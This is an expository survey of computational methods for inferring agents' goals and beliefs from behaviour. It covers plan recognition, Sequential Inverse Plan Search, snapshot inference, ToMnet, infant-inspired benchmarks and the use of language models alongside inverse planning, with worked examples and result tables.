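A general-purpose planner is a program that takes a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions, and returns a plan. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, used such programs to recognise goals. Their method keeps a goal as a candidate if at least one optimal plan for it includes the observed actions. In one example, someone is stacking blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray", and each word takes at least 14 moves. Including the observed moves would make "year" and "yeast" take longer, so only "tray" remains.

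This method rules out the true goal after a single wasteful action, and it doesn't rank the goals that remain. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, solved both problems the following year by calculating two costs for each goal. The first, c(G, O), is the cost of the cheapest plan for goal G that includes the observed actions O. The second, c(G, not O), is the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The likelihood depends on the difference:

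P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × [c(G, O) − c(G, not O)]))

The softmax rule can be applied to a choice between two plans. Suppose an observer sees a cook take a whisk from a drawer and thinks she is making either an omelette or toast. The omelette takes 8 actions with the whisk and 9 without it. Toast takes 5 actions, or 7 if she makes a pointless trip to the drawer. At β = 1, the probability of taking the whisk is 0.731 if she wants an omelette and 0.119 if she wants toast. With even priors, the posterior probability of the omelette is 0.86. The formula only compares plans for the same goal, so the omelette isn't penalized for taking longer than toast.

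The second cost also helps when the observed action is a good move towards several goals, like Alice's step south towards the silver and bronze trophies. Avoiding that step would take her two extra steps if she wanted silver but none if she wanted bronze, so the formula gives the step a probability of 0.881 if she wants silver and 0.5 if she wants bronze.

To obtain the two costs, Ramírez and Geffner add a switch to the planning problem for each observed action. The action turns on its switch only if the previous switch is already on. Requiring the last switch to be on at the end forces the plan to include the observed actions in the right order, and requiring it to be off excludes such plans. The planner needs no changes. The method still works if the observer missed some of the actor's actions, because the plan can contain other actions between the observed ones.

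The running time depends heavily on the planner. In a version of the block-stacking problem with 20 possible words, Ramírez and Geffner had to solve 40 planning problems for each case. When the observer had seen half of the actor's actions, a planner that always finds an optimal plan took an average of 24 minutes, and the true goal was always among those ranked most likely. A planner that stops at the first plan it finds took under a minute, but the true goal was among those ranked most likely in only 54% of cases. In a package-delivery problem, the faster planner reduced the time from almost 14 minutes to about 5 seconds with no more errors than the slower one.

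Even with a perfect planner, the result is approximate because the formula compares only the best plan that includes the observed action with the best plan that doesn't. If four plans are equally good and only one includes the observed action, that action should have a probability of about 0.25, but the formula gives it 0.5. The method also assumes that actions have predictable results and that both actor and observer know the starting state. It further assumes that the actor can still reach its goal, so it can't recognise the goal of someone who has made an irreversible mistake.

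### Following the actor with partial plans

People rarely plan everything before they start. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues built this into the forward model in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). Their actor searches for a while, follows the most promising partial plan it has found, and searches again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. An observer who assumes the actor plans this way can also plan a little at a time.

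The actor searches by estimating the total distance of a path through each state, which is the distance from the start plus a rough guess of the distance left to the goal. It usually explores the state with the lowest estimate next, but sometimes picks another. The length of the search is random and averaged 38 states in the main tests.

The observer's algorithm is called *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS). It works with a collection of *particles*, each of which is a guess about the actor's goal together with a plan the actor might be following. It has five steps:

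1. Draw a set of goals from the prior and give each particle one of them, with an empty plan and an equal weight.
2. When a new observation arrives, check whether each particle's plan already covers this moment and this state. If it doesn't, run a short search to extend the plan. Otherwise do no planning.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation if its plan is right.
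4. If a few particles have most of the weight, draw a new set in proportion to the weights. This *resampling* copies good guesses and drops bad ones.
5. After resampling, propose a change to each particle and accept or reject it by a rule that keeps the set faithful to the posterior. This step is called *rejuvenation*.

The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by particles with that goal. Suppose there are ten particles for goal A and ten for goal B, and the actor steps east. If eight of the A particles and one of the B particles had planned that step, the probability of A is about 8/9, or 0.89. The observer estimates the likelihood of the step from how many simulated planners would have taken it, rather than calculating it directly.

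The particles that predicted something else keep a little weight, because SIPS allows for errors in what the observer sees. In the main tests, a particle whose predicted position was one square off kept about one three-thousandth of the weight it would have had if the prediction had been correct.

Resampling can remove every particle with the true goal if the actor starts in a misleading direction. Rejuvenation can restore that goal by proposing goals close to the actor's current position. It can also replan from roughly the point where a particle's plan stopped matching the actor's behaviour.

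### Why a short search can explain a failure

The softmax rule treats each wrong step as an independent mistake. For the actor on the line at β = 1, five wrong steps in a row have a probability of about 1 in 40,000. Lowering β makes a long detour more probable, but the observer learns less from every step. If the actor instead plans with a limited search, a single short-sighted plan can produce the whole detour.

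Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show how this works in a maze where an agent wants one of three gems and each key opens only one door. In one case, the agent walks past two keys it will need and uses its only key on the first of the doors between it and the blue gem, so it can never reach the gem. A short search could easily produce this mistake, because going through the first door brings the agent closer to the blue gem. SIPS favours the blue gem even before the agent unlocks the door, and still does afterwards.

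The cost-difference method can't infer the agent's goal from this mistake. Once the agent has used its key, no plan leads to any gem, so the method gives all three gems the same probability. An observer who uses the softmax rule favours the red gem, partly because it takes less time to reach.

In another case, the agent sets off as though it wants the yellow gem, then turns back for a second key, which it needs to reach the blue gem. SIPS begins to favour the blue gem soon after the agent turns. The softmax observer still favours the yellow gem because it treats the steps back as random errors. In a pilot study with at most eight participants, SIPS's inferences correlated at 0.89 with people's average judgments over ten such paths, compared with 0.51 for the softmax observer's.

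### Accuracy and running time

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared the methods on four larger sets of problems. In one, a taxi carries a passenger across a grid. The others are the gem maze, block stacking, and a security problem in which an intruder may be planning any of 20 combinations of attacks on a group of servers. Bayesian IRL, the softmax method from the previous section, used value iteration on a sample of the states.

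The table covers actors that planned imperfectly. It shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three-quarters of the actions, with the average computing time per action in brackets.

| Problem | Goals | States | SIPS | Cost difference | Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67% (2.3 s) | 100% (7.7 s) | 92% (0.2 s) |
| Gem maze | 3 | about 10⁵ | 70% (0.9 s) | 83% (3.1 s) | 33% (133 s) |
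| Block stacking | 5 | about 10⁵ | 97% (4.4 s) | 100% (39 s) | 53% (61 s) |
| Intruder | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 80% (27 s) | 100% (330 s) | 5% (1,040 s) |

Bayesian IRL was fast and accurate on the taxi problem, which has few enough states (125) to solve completely. In the gem maze and the intruder problem, it did no better than guessing. It ran on a different computer from the other methods, so only large differences between its running times and theirs are informative.

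The cost-difference method was the most accurate on every problem, but it was three to twelve times slower than SIPS because it plans again for every goal after each action. In the taxi problem, it always ranked the true goal first but gave that goal an average probability of only 0.53.

These results don't test the main reason for using SIPS, that it can infer goals from failed plans. Most of the problems had no irreversible mistakes, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left out rejuvenation because it was slow and hard to tune. The evidence on failed plans comes from the small set of paths in the gem maze.

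Encouragingly, SIPS also worked on plans made by five real people, though it was not given their method of planning. It ranked the true goal first in 79% of the gem problems and 73% of the block problems. It did much worse at block stacking when simulated actors used a very crude estimate of the distance to the goal, partly because those actors behaved almost at random.

SIPS gives an approximate answer that depends on which particles it draws, and the computation it needs still grows with the number of possible goals. The word-guessing model in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* extends SIPS to avoid checking every word. It divides each new word's weight by the probability of proposing that word, so that easily proposed words don't get too much weight. A word that the model never proposes gets zero probability.

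### Inferring a goal from a single snapshot

Sometimes an observer sees only where the actor is, not how it got there. For example, a photograph might show someone near a door who could be leaving, arriving or passing by. The observer sees no actions to evaluate, so it has to consider all the routes that might have led to that position.

The likelihood of a snapshot is the chance of catching the actor in the position shown if it has a particular goal. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) assume in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* that the snapshot was equally likely to show any moment of the journey. A path through the observed position therefore contributes its probability divided by its length to the likelihood.

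Suppose the actor on the line makes no mistakes and is equally likely to have started on any of the five squares between A and B. The observer sees it on the square next to A. If it wants A, it passes through that square wherever it started, and the probability of seeing it there is 1/5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or 0.46. If it wants B, it must have started on that square, and the probability is 1/5 × 1/5, or 0.04. With equal priors, the probability that it wants A is 0.92.

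With more starting points and routes, a program has to estimate this sum from a sample. The obvious way is to simulate journeys from possible starting points and discard those that miss the observed position, which most do. Chandra and colleagues report that an earlier study needed over 300,000 simulated journeys per goal in a grid of 49 squares.

Their method starts from the observed position instead. It simulates a future from there to the goal, then builds a past by stepping backwards, usually choosing earlier positions from which the actor would probably have made the next move. A random draw at each step decides whether to stop. The method adjusts the weight of each path to correct for these choices, so the estimate is right on average. The idea comes from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera because most light from a lamp never reaches the camera.

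Chandra and colleagues used 10 samples per goal, 30,000 times fewer than the earlier study, though this ratio doesn't measure the saving in running time. They describe the results as close to the final answer, which is fair for some problems but not all. The table gives the average error with 10 samples, compared with their own method using 1,000 samples, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap.

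| Problem | Simulating forwards | Working backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gems in an open grid, any starting point | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Gems behind locked doors, no key in hand | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Unfinished word in blocks | 0.99 | 0.36 |

When Chandra and colleagues used 10,000 forward simulations as the reference instead, the error for the locked doors rose to 0.41, though working backwards was still the better method.

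Chandra and colleagues recruited 200 people to make the same inferences from still pictures. In the block problem, for example, a fire alarm had interrupted someone spelling a word, and people judged which blocks that person had touched. The model's answers correlated strongly with theirs. This shows that the method reaches human-like conclusions, but not that people imagine pasts in the same way. Chandra and colleagues suggest tracking eye movements to find out. The method still checks every goal on the list, so it can handle many possible pasts but not many possible goals.

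### Doing the work in advance

The methods described so far repeat their computation for every new case. *Amortised inference* does most of the computation beforehand by training a neural network. A program draws goals from the prior, uses the forward model to simulate actors pursuing them, and trains the network to infer each goal from the simulated behaviour. As *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) explains, the trained network can then give a posterior for new data almost immediately.

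Whether the network reduces the total amount of planning depends on how often the observer will use it. If training takes 100,000 simulated journeys and exact inference takes 90 planning problems per case, the network starts to reduce the total after about 1,100 cases. Training it would be worthwhile for a household robot that watches the same family every day, but not for a single puzzle.

A network can also assign a high probability to the wrong goal when the behaviour is unlike its training cases. It doesn't calculate how well each goal explains the behaviour, so the observer can't tell when no goal explains it well, as they could with inverse planning.

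*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) reduces this risk by using the network only to suggest goals, which inverse planning then checks. In the paper's test, Alice wants to put two of ten blocks together, and Bob wants either to help or to hinder her. Alice has 45 possible goals and Bob has 2, so there are 90 combinations. To infer Bob's goal, the observer also has to model how Bob infers Alice's goal from her movements.

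With six particles, the method was about as accurate as checking all 90 combinations. The network was right about Alice's goal only about 17% of the time, but this is still useful because six suggestions at that rate would include the true goal about two times in three. Six random guesses from 45 goals would include it about one time in eight. A network that predicted Bob's goal directly, without any planning, did poorly.

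Using more particles made the probabilities more accurate but didn't improve the choice of the most likely goal. A small sample may include one good explanation and miss others that fit equally well, which makes the observer overconfident. The tests also simulated the actors with the same kind of planner that the observer assumed, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on people.

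Amortised inference can estimate beliefs as well as goals. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) trains a network to estimate an actor's beliefs from what it observed and did, because the exact posterior is intractable. The network gives each belief a separate yes-or-no probability, which is fast but doesn't capture how the beliefs depend on each other. If an actor is sure that a key is in exactly one of two boxes but has no idea which, the network can give each box a probability of 0.5. Treating those probabilities as independent implies a 50% chance that the actor thinks the key is in both boxes or in neither.

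Other recent systems use language models to reduce the number of hypotheses. *AutoToM*, for example, proposes a model of the actor for each question and adjusts it as needed.

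## Neural networks that learn to model other agents

Amortised inference still needs a forward model to simulate the actors that the network trains on. A network can do without one if it trains on the observed behaviour of many different actors, however they make their choices, and learns to predict what they do next. Nobody then has to specify how the actors plan or how often they make mistakes. The network has to learn these regularities from the behaviour, and they will help it predict a new actor only if that actor resembles those it trained on.

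*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) presents ToMnet, a neural network that learns to model other agents. Several later systems have extended it. The paper treats the task as *meta-learning*, in which the network learns over many encounters how to learn about new agents.

### The parts of ToMnet

The actors move around 11-by-11 mazes with random walls and four coloured objects. At each step an actor moves one square or stays put, and walking onto an object ends the episode. ToMnet's input includes the whole maze and every move, but not the actor's rewards or the program that controls it.

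ToMnet consists of three networks. The *character network* reads the actor's past episodes, turns each one into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together. The sum is an *embedding*, a numerical summary that later parts of the system can use. The *mental-state network* reads the character embedding and the current episode so far, and produces a second embedding that summarizes what the actor is currently trying to do.

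The *prediction network* takes both embeddings and the current state of the maze. It outputs a probability for each possible next action, the probability that the actor will end up at each object, and a map of the squares the actor is likely to visit, which gives more weight to visits that come sooner.

Training compares these outputs with what the actor really did. For the next action, the penalty is:

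loss = −log P(action taken | maze, character, mental state)

If the network gave the action a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if it gave 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The predictions of the objects and the map have similar penalties. Training adjusts all three networks together to reduce the total loss, which has no term for goals. Information about goals gets into the embeddings only because it improves the predictions.

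Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the trained weights to a prior, because the weights capture what the actors have in common, and compare each actor's embedding to a posterior.

### Actors that move at random

The actors in the first experiment had no goals. Each chose among its five actions with fixed probabilities, regardless of the maze. Actors in some populations nearly always made the same move, while those in others varied their moves. ToMnet received up to ten single moves by an actor, then predicted its first move in a new maze.

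This problem has an exact Bayesian answer. The researchers drew each actor's probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior over sets of probabilities, with a parameter α that is small for rigid actors and large for variable ones. If an actor has stepped left k times in n moves, the probability that it steps left next is:

P(left next) = (k + α) / (n + 5α)

| Population | Before any moves | After one step left | After five steps left |
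|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid (α = 0.01) | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Variable (α = 3) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

ToMnet came close to the exact answer without being given the formula or the value of α. It learned from 1,000 actors in each population, over 40,000 batches of 16 examples. A network trained on one population predicted another less accurately because it had learned the wrong prior for those actors.

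Another network, trained on both populations, learned to allow for either kind of actor. If the two kinds are equally common, an actor that steps left twice in a row is about four times as likely to be rigid as variable. An actor that steps left and then up is about 20 times as likely to be variable as rigid.

Only this experiment checks ToMnet against an exact posterior, and the network needed only to count moves. It is good evidence that training on many actors can produce both a prior and a way of updating it, but much weaker evidence about whether ToMnet's probabilities are accurate when the actors have goals.

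### Actors with a favourite object

In the second experiment, each actor strongly preferred one object, received a small penalty for every step, and planned its route by value iteration. For this and the later experiments, ToMnet trained on 2 million batches, or 32 million examples.

Given one actor's journey through one maze, ToMnet predicted the actor's next move, destination and route in a new maze with broad accuracy. It could also learn from single moves taken from different mazes, and its predictions improved with more moves. Even without any past behaviour, it did better than chance, because any actor in this population tends to leave a corner or head for the only object within reach.

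Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the character embedding to two numbers and plotted it for 100 actors. Actors with the same favourite object clustered together, although the network had never received labels for their favourites.

They then raised the cost of a step from 0.01 to 0.5 for a fifth of the actors, so those actors usually went to the nearest object. When ToMnet saw an actor take a long path to an orange object, it predicted that the actor would seek the orange one from anywhere in a new maze. When it saw an actor take the shortest path to a green object, it mostly predicted that the actor would again choose something close. Someone watching Ana's coffee runs would reason the same way. But these results are illustrative examples, so they don't show how well ToMnet weighs effort against reward in general.

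### Actors that learned their own behaviour

The actors in the third experiment were neural networks trained by trial and error, or *reinforcement learning*, to visit a marked square and then a favourite object. Some were blind and received only their own last action and reward, but had a memory. Others could see an area of five squares by five, and only some of these had a memory. Their designers chose the rewards but not the resulting behaviour, so nobody could have written an accurate decision rule in advance.

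ToMnet trained on 120 of these actors and then predicted the behaviour of 120 new ones. Each set came from only 30 separately trained networks, so its actors varied less than 120 separately trained ones would have. Rabinowitz and colleagues used each network four times, switching the objects it perceived to give it a different favourite.

The table shows the average loss on the new actors for versions of ToMnet with and without each embedding.

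| Embeddings available | Next action | Object reached | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Mental state only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Character only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

For the next action, a loss of 1.12 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.33 for the correct move, and a loss of 0.73 corresponds to 0.48. Guessing evenly among the five actions would give 0.20. All three predictions were more accurate when based on the actor's past than on the current episode, and the prediction of which object it would reach was much more accurate. Using both improved every prediction further.

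The character embedding needed eight numbers for this task, and the researchers initially saw little structure in them. After they added a penalty for the amount of information the embedding carried, two numbers tracked the kind of actor and two tracked its favourite object. For blind actors, the numbers for the favourite object stayed at their default value. A Bayesian observer would also keep its prior beliefs about the favourite, because a blind actor's behaviour doesn't show which object it prefers.

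The researchers also discovered from the embedding that the sighted actors without a memory fell into two groups, one that explored by following walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right. Learning from behaviour has an advantage here, because an inverse planner that can explain movement only by a goal and some noise would have to treat much of this wall-following as mistakes.

### When an object moves unseen

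Psychologists often test whether children understand false beliefs by having one person leave an object somewhere and then having another secretly move it. A child who understands that the first person doesn't know about the move will expect that person to look in the old place.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of this test into the maze. When an actor reached the marked square, the four objects had a 10% chance of swapping places. An actor with a five-by-five window would notice a swap up to two squares away, but otherwise kept acting on what it remembered. The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 such actors and tested it on 40 others.

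In the test, an actor saw its favourite object, left it to reach the marked square, and could then turn back. It became much less likely to turn back after a swap within its view, but a swap out of view didn't change its behaviour. ToMnet predicted the same pattern, even though its input included every swap. However, it wrongly predicted that distant swaps would have some effect on actors that could not have seen them.

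The researchers retrained ToMnet without any swaps to check whether it had only memorised what actors do after unseen swaps. The results were qualitatively the same, so the network must have learned something more general from ordinary journeys.

The network may still have learned something narrower than a concept of belief. In ordinary journeys, an actor doesn't respond to objects it has never seen, so the network could learn to ignore distant objects and track what the actor has passed. That would be enough for this test, but it wouldn't help with an actor who had heard about the swap from someone else. BToM could handle that case by adding another source of evidence to the actor's belief.

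In the final experiment, ToMnet predicted beliefs directly. The researchers trained the actors to report where they thought each object was, giving a probability for each of the 121 squares and for the object being absent. ToMnet learned to predict these reports from the actors' movements. It correctly predicted that actors with a narrower view would hold more false beliefs. It could infer from past behaviour that an actor was blind or saw only the adjacent squares, but could hardly distinguish a seven-by-seven window from a nine-by-nine one.

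These predictions required the actors' reports as training labels. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that an observer rarely has such direct access to other minds and can't learn to predict beliefs about everything. The reports also had no influence on the actors' actions. Both came from the same internal state, but an actor's report could in principle differ from the information guiding its movement.

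### How much depends on the training data

Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin are more sceptical in their short paper in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind in AI. They re-implemented ToMnet with more varied mazes and a network that predicts one action at a time. Their version, ToMnet-N, predicted routes accurately and replicated the false-belief test. They attribute its success mainly to patterns in the training data, and they say about 10% of that data covered false-belief scenarios.

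The paper offers little evidence for this explanation. It reports no scores and no comparison between networks trained with and without those scenarios. The original researchers did make that comparison, and ToMnet reproduced the pattern even when its training included no swaps. ToMnet-N also leaves out the mental-state network, so ToMnet may not have the same weaknesses.

Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin raise a broader doubt that is harder to dismiss. They point out that young children pass false-belief tests with very little exposure, while ToMnet needed millions of examples. ToMnet's new actors and mazes also came from the same random process as its training cases, so its good predictions on them can't show whether it would predict well when a familiar goal appears in an unfamiliar kind of situation.

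### Tests from infant research

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a model's expectations about an agent match those of an infant who understands goals. The model is shown eight short videos of a simple shape moving around a grid, then two possible endings. One is the ending such an infant should expect, and the other usually looks more like the earlier videos but makes less sense. The model earns a point if its measured surprise is higher for the less sensible ending, so guessing gives 50% on average.

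Models can first train on 28,000 background episodes, all with sensible endings, which separately cover the skills that the test combines. In some, an actor consistently prefers one of two objects right beside it. In others, an actor crosses the grid to a single object. In the test, an actor crosses the grid to one of two objects.

Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks based on ToMnet's design. Two predict the actor's next action, and the third predicts the next frame of the video. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues later tested an inverse planner in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022). The table gives the percentage of pairs each model judged correctly on six of the tests. The simple and recurrent networks differ in how they summarise the first eight videos.

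| What the model should expect | Inverse planner | Actions, simple | Actions, recurrent | Video, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor wants the same object in a new place | 99.7 | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| A preference belongs to one actor, not all | 99.2 | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| The actor may settle for less if its favourite is out of reach | 99.7 | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| The actor takes a shorter path when a barrier moves | 94.9 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
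| An inefficient actor may stay inefficient | 96.6 | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| The actor fetches a key only when a barrier blocks its goal | 99.7 | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

The networks were excellent at predicting short paths but did poorly on most of the other tests. The lowest score, 26.3%, came from a test that switches the positions of two objects after eight videos in which the actor's favourite is always in roughly the same place. The simple network had learned where the actor goes instead of which object it wants. In about 70% of trials, the recurrent networks predicted that the actor would go to the nearer object, regardless of which one it preferred.

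The inverse planner infers both the actor's preferences and its rationality parameter β from the eight videos. Suppose the actor on the line wants A, and β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. After eight steps towards A, the probability that β is 2 rises to 0.91, and the chance that the next step is wrong is only 0.04. If four of the eight steps had gone the wrong way, β would almost certainly be 0.5, and the chance of another wrong step would be 0.27. A wrong step is therefore much more surprising after eight correct steps than after a mixed record. The planner rates an ending as implausible if it sharply changes the estimate of the goal or of β, or if the model can't explain the movement at all.

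This comparison favours the planner. Its designers wrote the rules for walls, keys and locks by hand and gave it the exact positions of the objects, while the networks had to learn how the grid works. The designers also built in principles that the benchmark tests, such as stable preferences and the tendency to give up on unreachable objects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more engineering, especially in realistic settings. The scores show how useful the right assumptions are to an observer that already has them. They date from 2021 and 2022, so they don't measure how well newer networks would do.

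*AGENT* (2021) is a similar benchmark that includes human ratings for comparison. It covers preferences, efficient movement, hidden obstacles and trade-offs between cost and reward. An inverse planner again outperformed a version of ToMnet in almost all conditions, especially when the test cases differed more from the training cases. This planner also depended on an accurate reconstruction of the three-dimensional scene and a built-in model of its physics. According to Gandhi and colleagues, training and test cases differ less in *AGENT* than in their own benchmark, which may be why networks that predict actions do better on it.

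### Giving a network separate beliefs and desires

ToMnet's embeddings can mix an actor's beliefs, desires and habits in any way that helps prediction. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a network separate channels for beliefs and desires. It trains the network on simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places in six categories, such as food or classes.

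Each pedestrian has lasting preferences and may believe that up to five places are closed, though every place is open. On each trip, the pedestrian picks a category, chooses a place in it that he believes is open, and takes a nearly shortest path there.

The network estimates a pedestrian's desires from ten of his other trips. It estimates his beliefs by comparing those trips with five recent ones, since someone who has stopped going to a favourite café may think it is closed. It then predicts his destination from his path so far and these two estimates, so the earlier trips affect the prediction only through the estimates. A user can therefore edit a belief or desire and see how the prediction changes.

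The table shows how often each observer named the correct destination after seeing part of the path. The pedestrians were new to the networks and had combinations of false beliefs that did not occur in training. Random guesses would be right about 4% of the time.

| Observer | 25% of path | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with current path only | 10.4 | 27.5 | 41.0 | 43.8 |
| Network with earlier trips as well | 15.4 | 28.3 | 37.6 | 41.5 |
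| The same, also trained on beliefs and desires | 17.5 | 28.8 | 40.9 | 44.9 |
| Network with separate channels | 17.3 | 38.0 | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| Informed Bayesian planner | 29.8 | 39.8 | 58.3 | 94.2 |

The third network is the fairest comparison because it had the same information and training labels as the new design but didn't have to predict through the separate channels. The new design outperformed it by about 9 percentage points halfway along the path and by about 11 at the two later stages.

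The Bayesian planner starts with the places a pedestrian has visited most often, then applies a softmax rule to each step. Doering and colleagues treat its score as an approximate upper bound because the simulated pedestrians walk almost exactly as it assumes. It could do much worse on pedestrians who walk differently. The bound isn't strict even for the simulated pedestrians, since the planner has no variable for beliefs. When familiar pedestrians were halfway along their paths, the network scored slightly higher than the planner, 36.3% to 34.8%.

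The gap is largest when the whole path is visible and the pedestrian has already arrived. The planner is then right 94% of the time and the network 56%. Doering and colleagues explain that the network averages over all the steps, which dilutes the evidence from the last one.

The two channels correspond to beliefs and desires because the simulator provided the true values of both during training. No such labels exist for real pedestrians. Doering and colleagues suggest using past destinations as a substitute for desires, and changes of route after a publicised disruption as evidence of beliefs, but they have not yet tried this.

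Even with perfect labels, the belief channel was weak. For 76% of places, it correctly classified whether a pedestrian believed the place was open or closed, but always answering "open" would score at least 79%, because no pedestrian thinks more than five of the 24 places are closed. Training had given extra weight to closed places, so Doering and colleagues prefer a measure that balances missed closures against false alarms. On that measure the channel scored 33%, compared with zero for always answering "open". Removing the belief channel changed the accuracy of the predicted destinations by less than one percentage point.

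Editing the channels gave similarly uneven results. When the researchers replaced a pedestrian's desires with an equal preference for the four places in another category, the predicted probability of that category rose by an average of 34 percentage points. When they marked his true destination as closed halfway through the trip, its probability fell by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. It should have dropped to zero, because pedestrians in the simulator never go to a place they believe is closed.

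### Whether an embedding represents a goal

In an inverse planner, a goal is clearly defined as a state of the world, and the planner can work out how an actor would pursue it in any layout whose rules it knows. The designer must supply those rules, the list of goals and an account of how actors choose. ToMnet needs none of these, but it needs a large population of actors whose behaviour varies in relevant ways.

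Some evidence suggests that ToMnet's character embedding represents an actor's goal. The embedding groups actors by their favourite object, and the network's predictions depend on it. When Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the network another actor's character embedding, the loss for the next action rose from 0.73 to 1.69, slightly worse than guessing evenly among the five actions. The network also predicts different routes to the same object in different mazes, as it would have to if the embedding represented the actor's goal.

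The simple network's results on the infant tests show why this may not be enough. While the favourite object stayed in one place, "wants this object" and "goes to this place" led to the same predictions, so it was impossible to tell from good predictions which of the two the embedding represented. The difference appeared only when the objects switched places. An observer who relies on a learned embedding therefore has to find features that always occurred together in training, separate them, and test which one the predictions depend on.

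Part of a network needs testing even if it has a name. Editing Doering and colleagues' clearly labelled belief channel barely changes the prediction. ToMnet's character embedding affects the predictions a great deal, although it has no labels. Before using either to decide what an actor wants, an observer would need to change the surroundings or the embedding and check that the predicted behaviour changes as it should.

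## Combining language models with inverse planning

Someone has to specify the environment, the possible goals and the actions available to the agent before an inverse planner can infer the agent's goal. ToMnet avoids this work, but its embeddings are hard to interpret. Since 2023, several research groups have used language models to write the specification, while still representing goals and beliefs explicitly and weighing them with Bayes' rule.

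A language model can translate a story or video into a formal planning problem, propose goals and beliefs the actor might have, or estimate how likely someone with a given goal and belief is to take an action. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses it for the last two tasks. The model generates hypotheses about a person's preferences, then reasons through the choice from that person's point of view. A system like this can handle situations its designers never considered, but fewer of its probabilities come from a calculation that anyone can check.

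### From a story to a posterior

NIPE, the source of the earlier example about Alice and three trophies, uses the language model only as a translator. In another of its stories, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver is three steps south of her and the bronze is five steps south of her. Alice walks four steps south, and the task is to infer which trophy she wants.

1. GPT-3.5 translates each sentence into code, guided by two or three examples in its prompt. The program rejects code that fails its checks and asks for another version.
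2. NIPE generates a map that fits the description. It writes the map and the rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard format that lists the objects in a problem and what each action requires and changes.
3. It gives each trophy a prior inversely proportional to its distance from Alice.
4. A planner finds the cheapest route to each trophy from every square she visits, and the softmax rule converts the costs into the probability of each step.
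5. Bayes' rule combines these probabilities with the prior.

The table shows this calculation for β = 1. The calculation assumes that Alice can move in four directions or stand still, and that standing still is penalized as much as a step unless she has reached the trophy she wants.

| | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she moves | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| After three steps south | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
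| After four steps south | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

The first three steps are equally good moves towards silver and bronze, so silver stays ahead only because it started closer to Alice. Her fourth step takes her past silver. When Ying and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly, both favoured silver.

Across 18 stories, NIPE's answers had a correlation of 0.93 with the average judgments of 46 people. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 reached 0.66 by itself, and GPT-3.5 reached only 0.10, though it worked well enough as NIPE's translator. The language models did worst on stories with the unusual rule that a key opens only doors of a different colour. On these stories, GPT-4's correlation was close to zero and GPT-3.5's was negative, as if it had matched keys to doors of the same colour.

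### A language model in place of the planner

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder test, with 600 questions about people looking for things in simulated homes. Each question comes with a video, a written description and two possible answers. In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass on the kitchen table, opens and closes a cabinet, and moves on. According to the text, there is a cupcake in the microwave. Emily is more likely to want the cupcake, because she could have picked up the glass already. An observer needs both the video and the text to work this out.

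Their system, BIP-ALM, uses GPT-4 to turn the text into statements such as "the apple is in the fridge", and a vision program to extract similar statements from the video. It then compares the two answers, each a combination of a goal and a belief:

odds = Π [P(action | goal 1, belief 1) / P(action | goal 2, belief 2)] × ratio of the beliefs' probabilities

The product runs over all the actions so far, and the last term measures how well each belief fits what the person has seen. A small language model with 6 or 7 billion parameters supplies the action probabilities. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 simulated videos labelled with the person's goals and beliefs. This is a form of amortised inference that uses a trained network as the forward model and still compares hypotheses about goals and beliefs using Bayes' rule.

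With both video and text, BIP-ALM answered 76.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.0% for people and 44.0% for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4V was right 94% of the time when someone was about to look in the correct place for an object, but 13% of the time when the object was somewhere else. It seems to have confused what the person believed with what was true.

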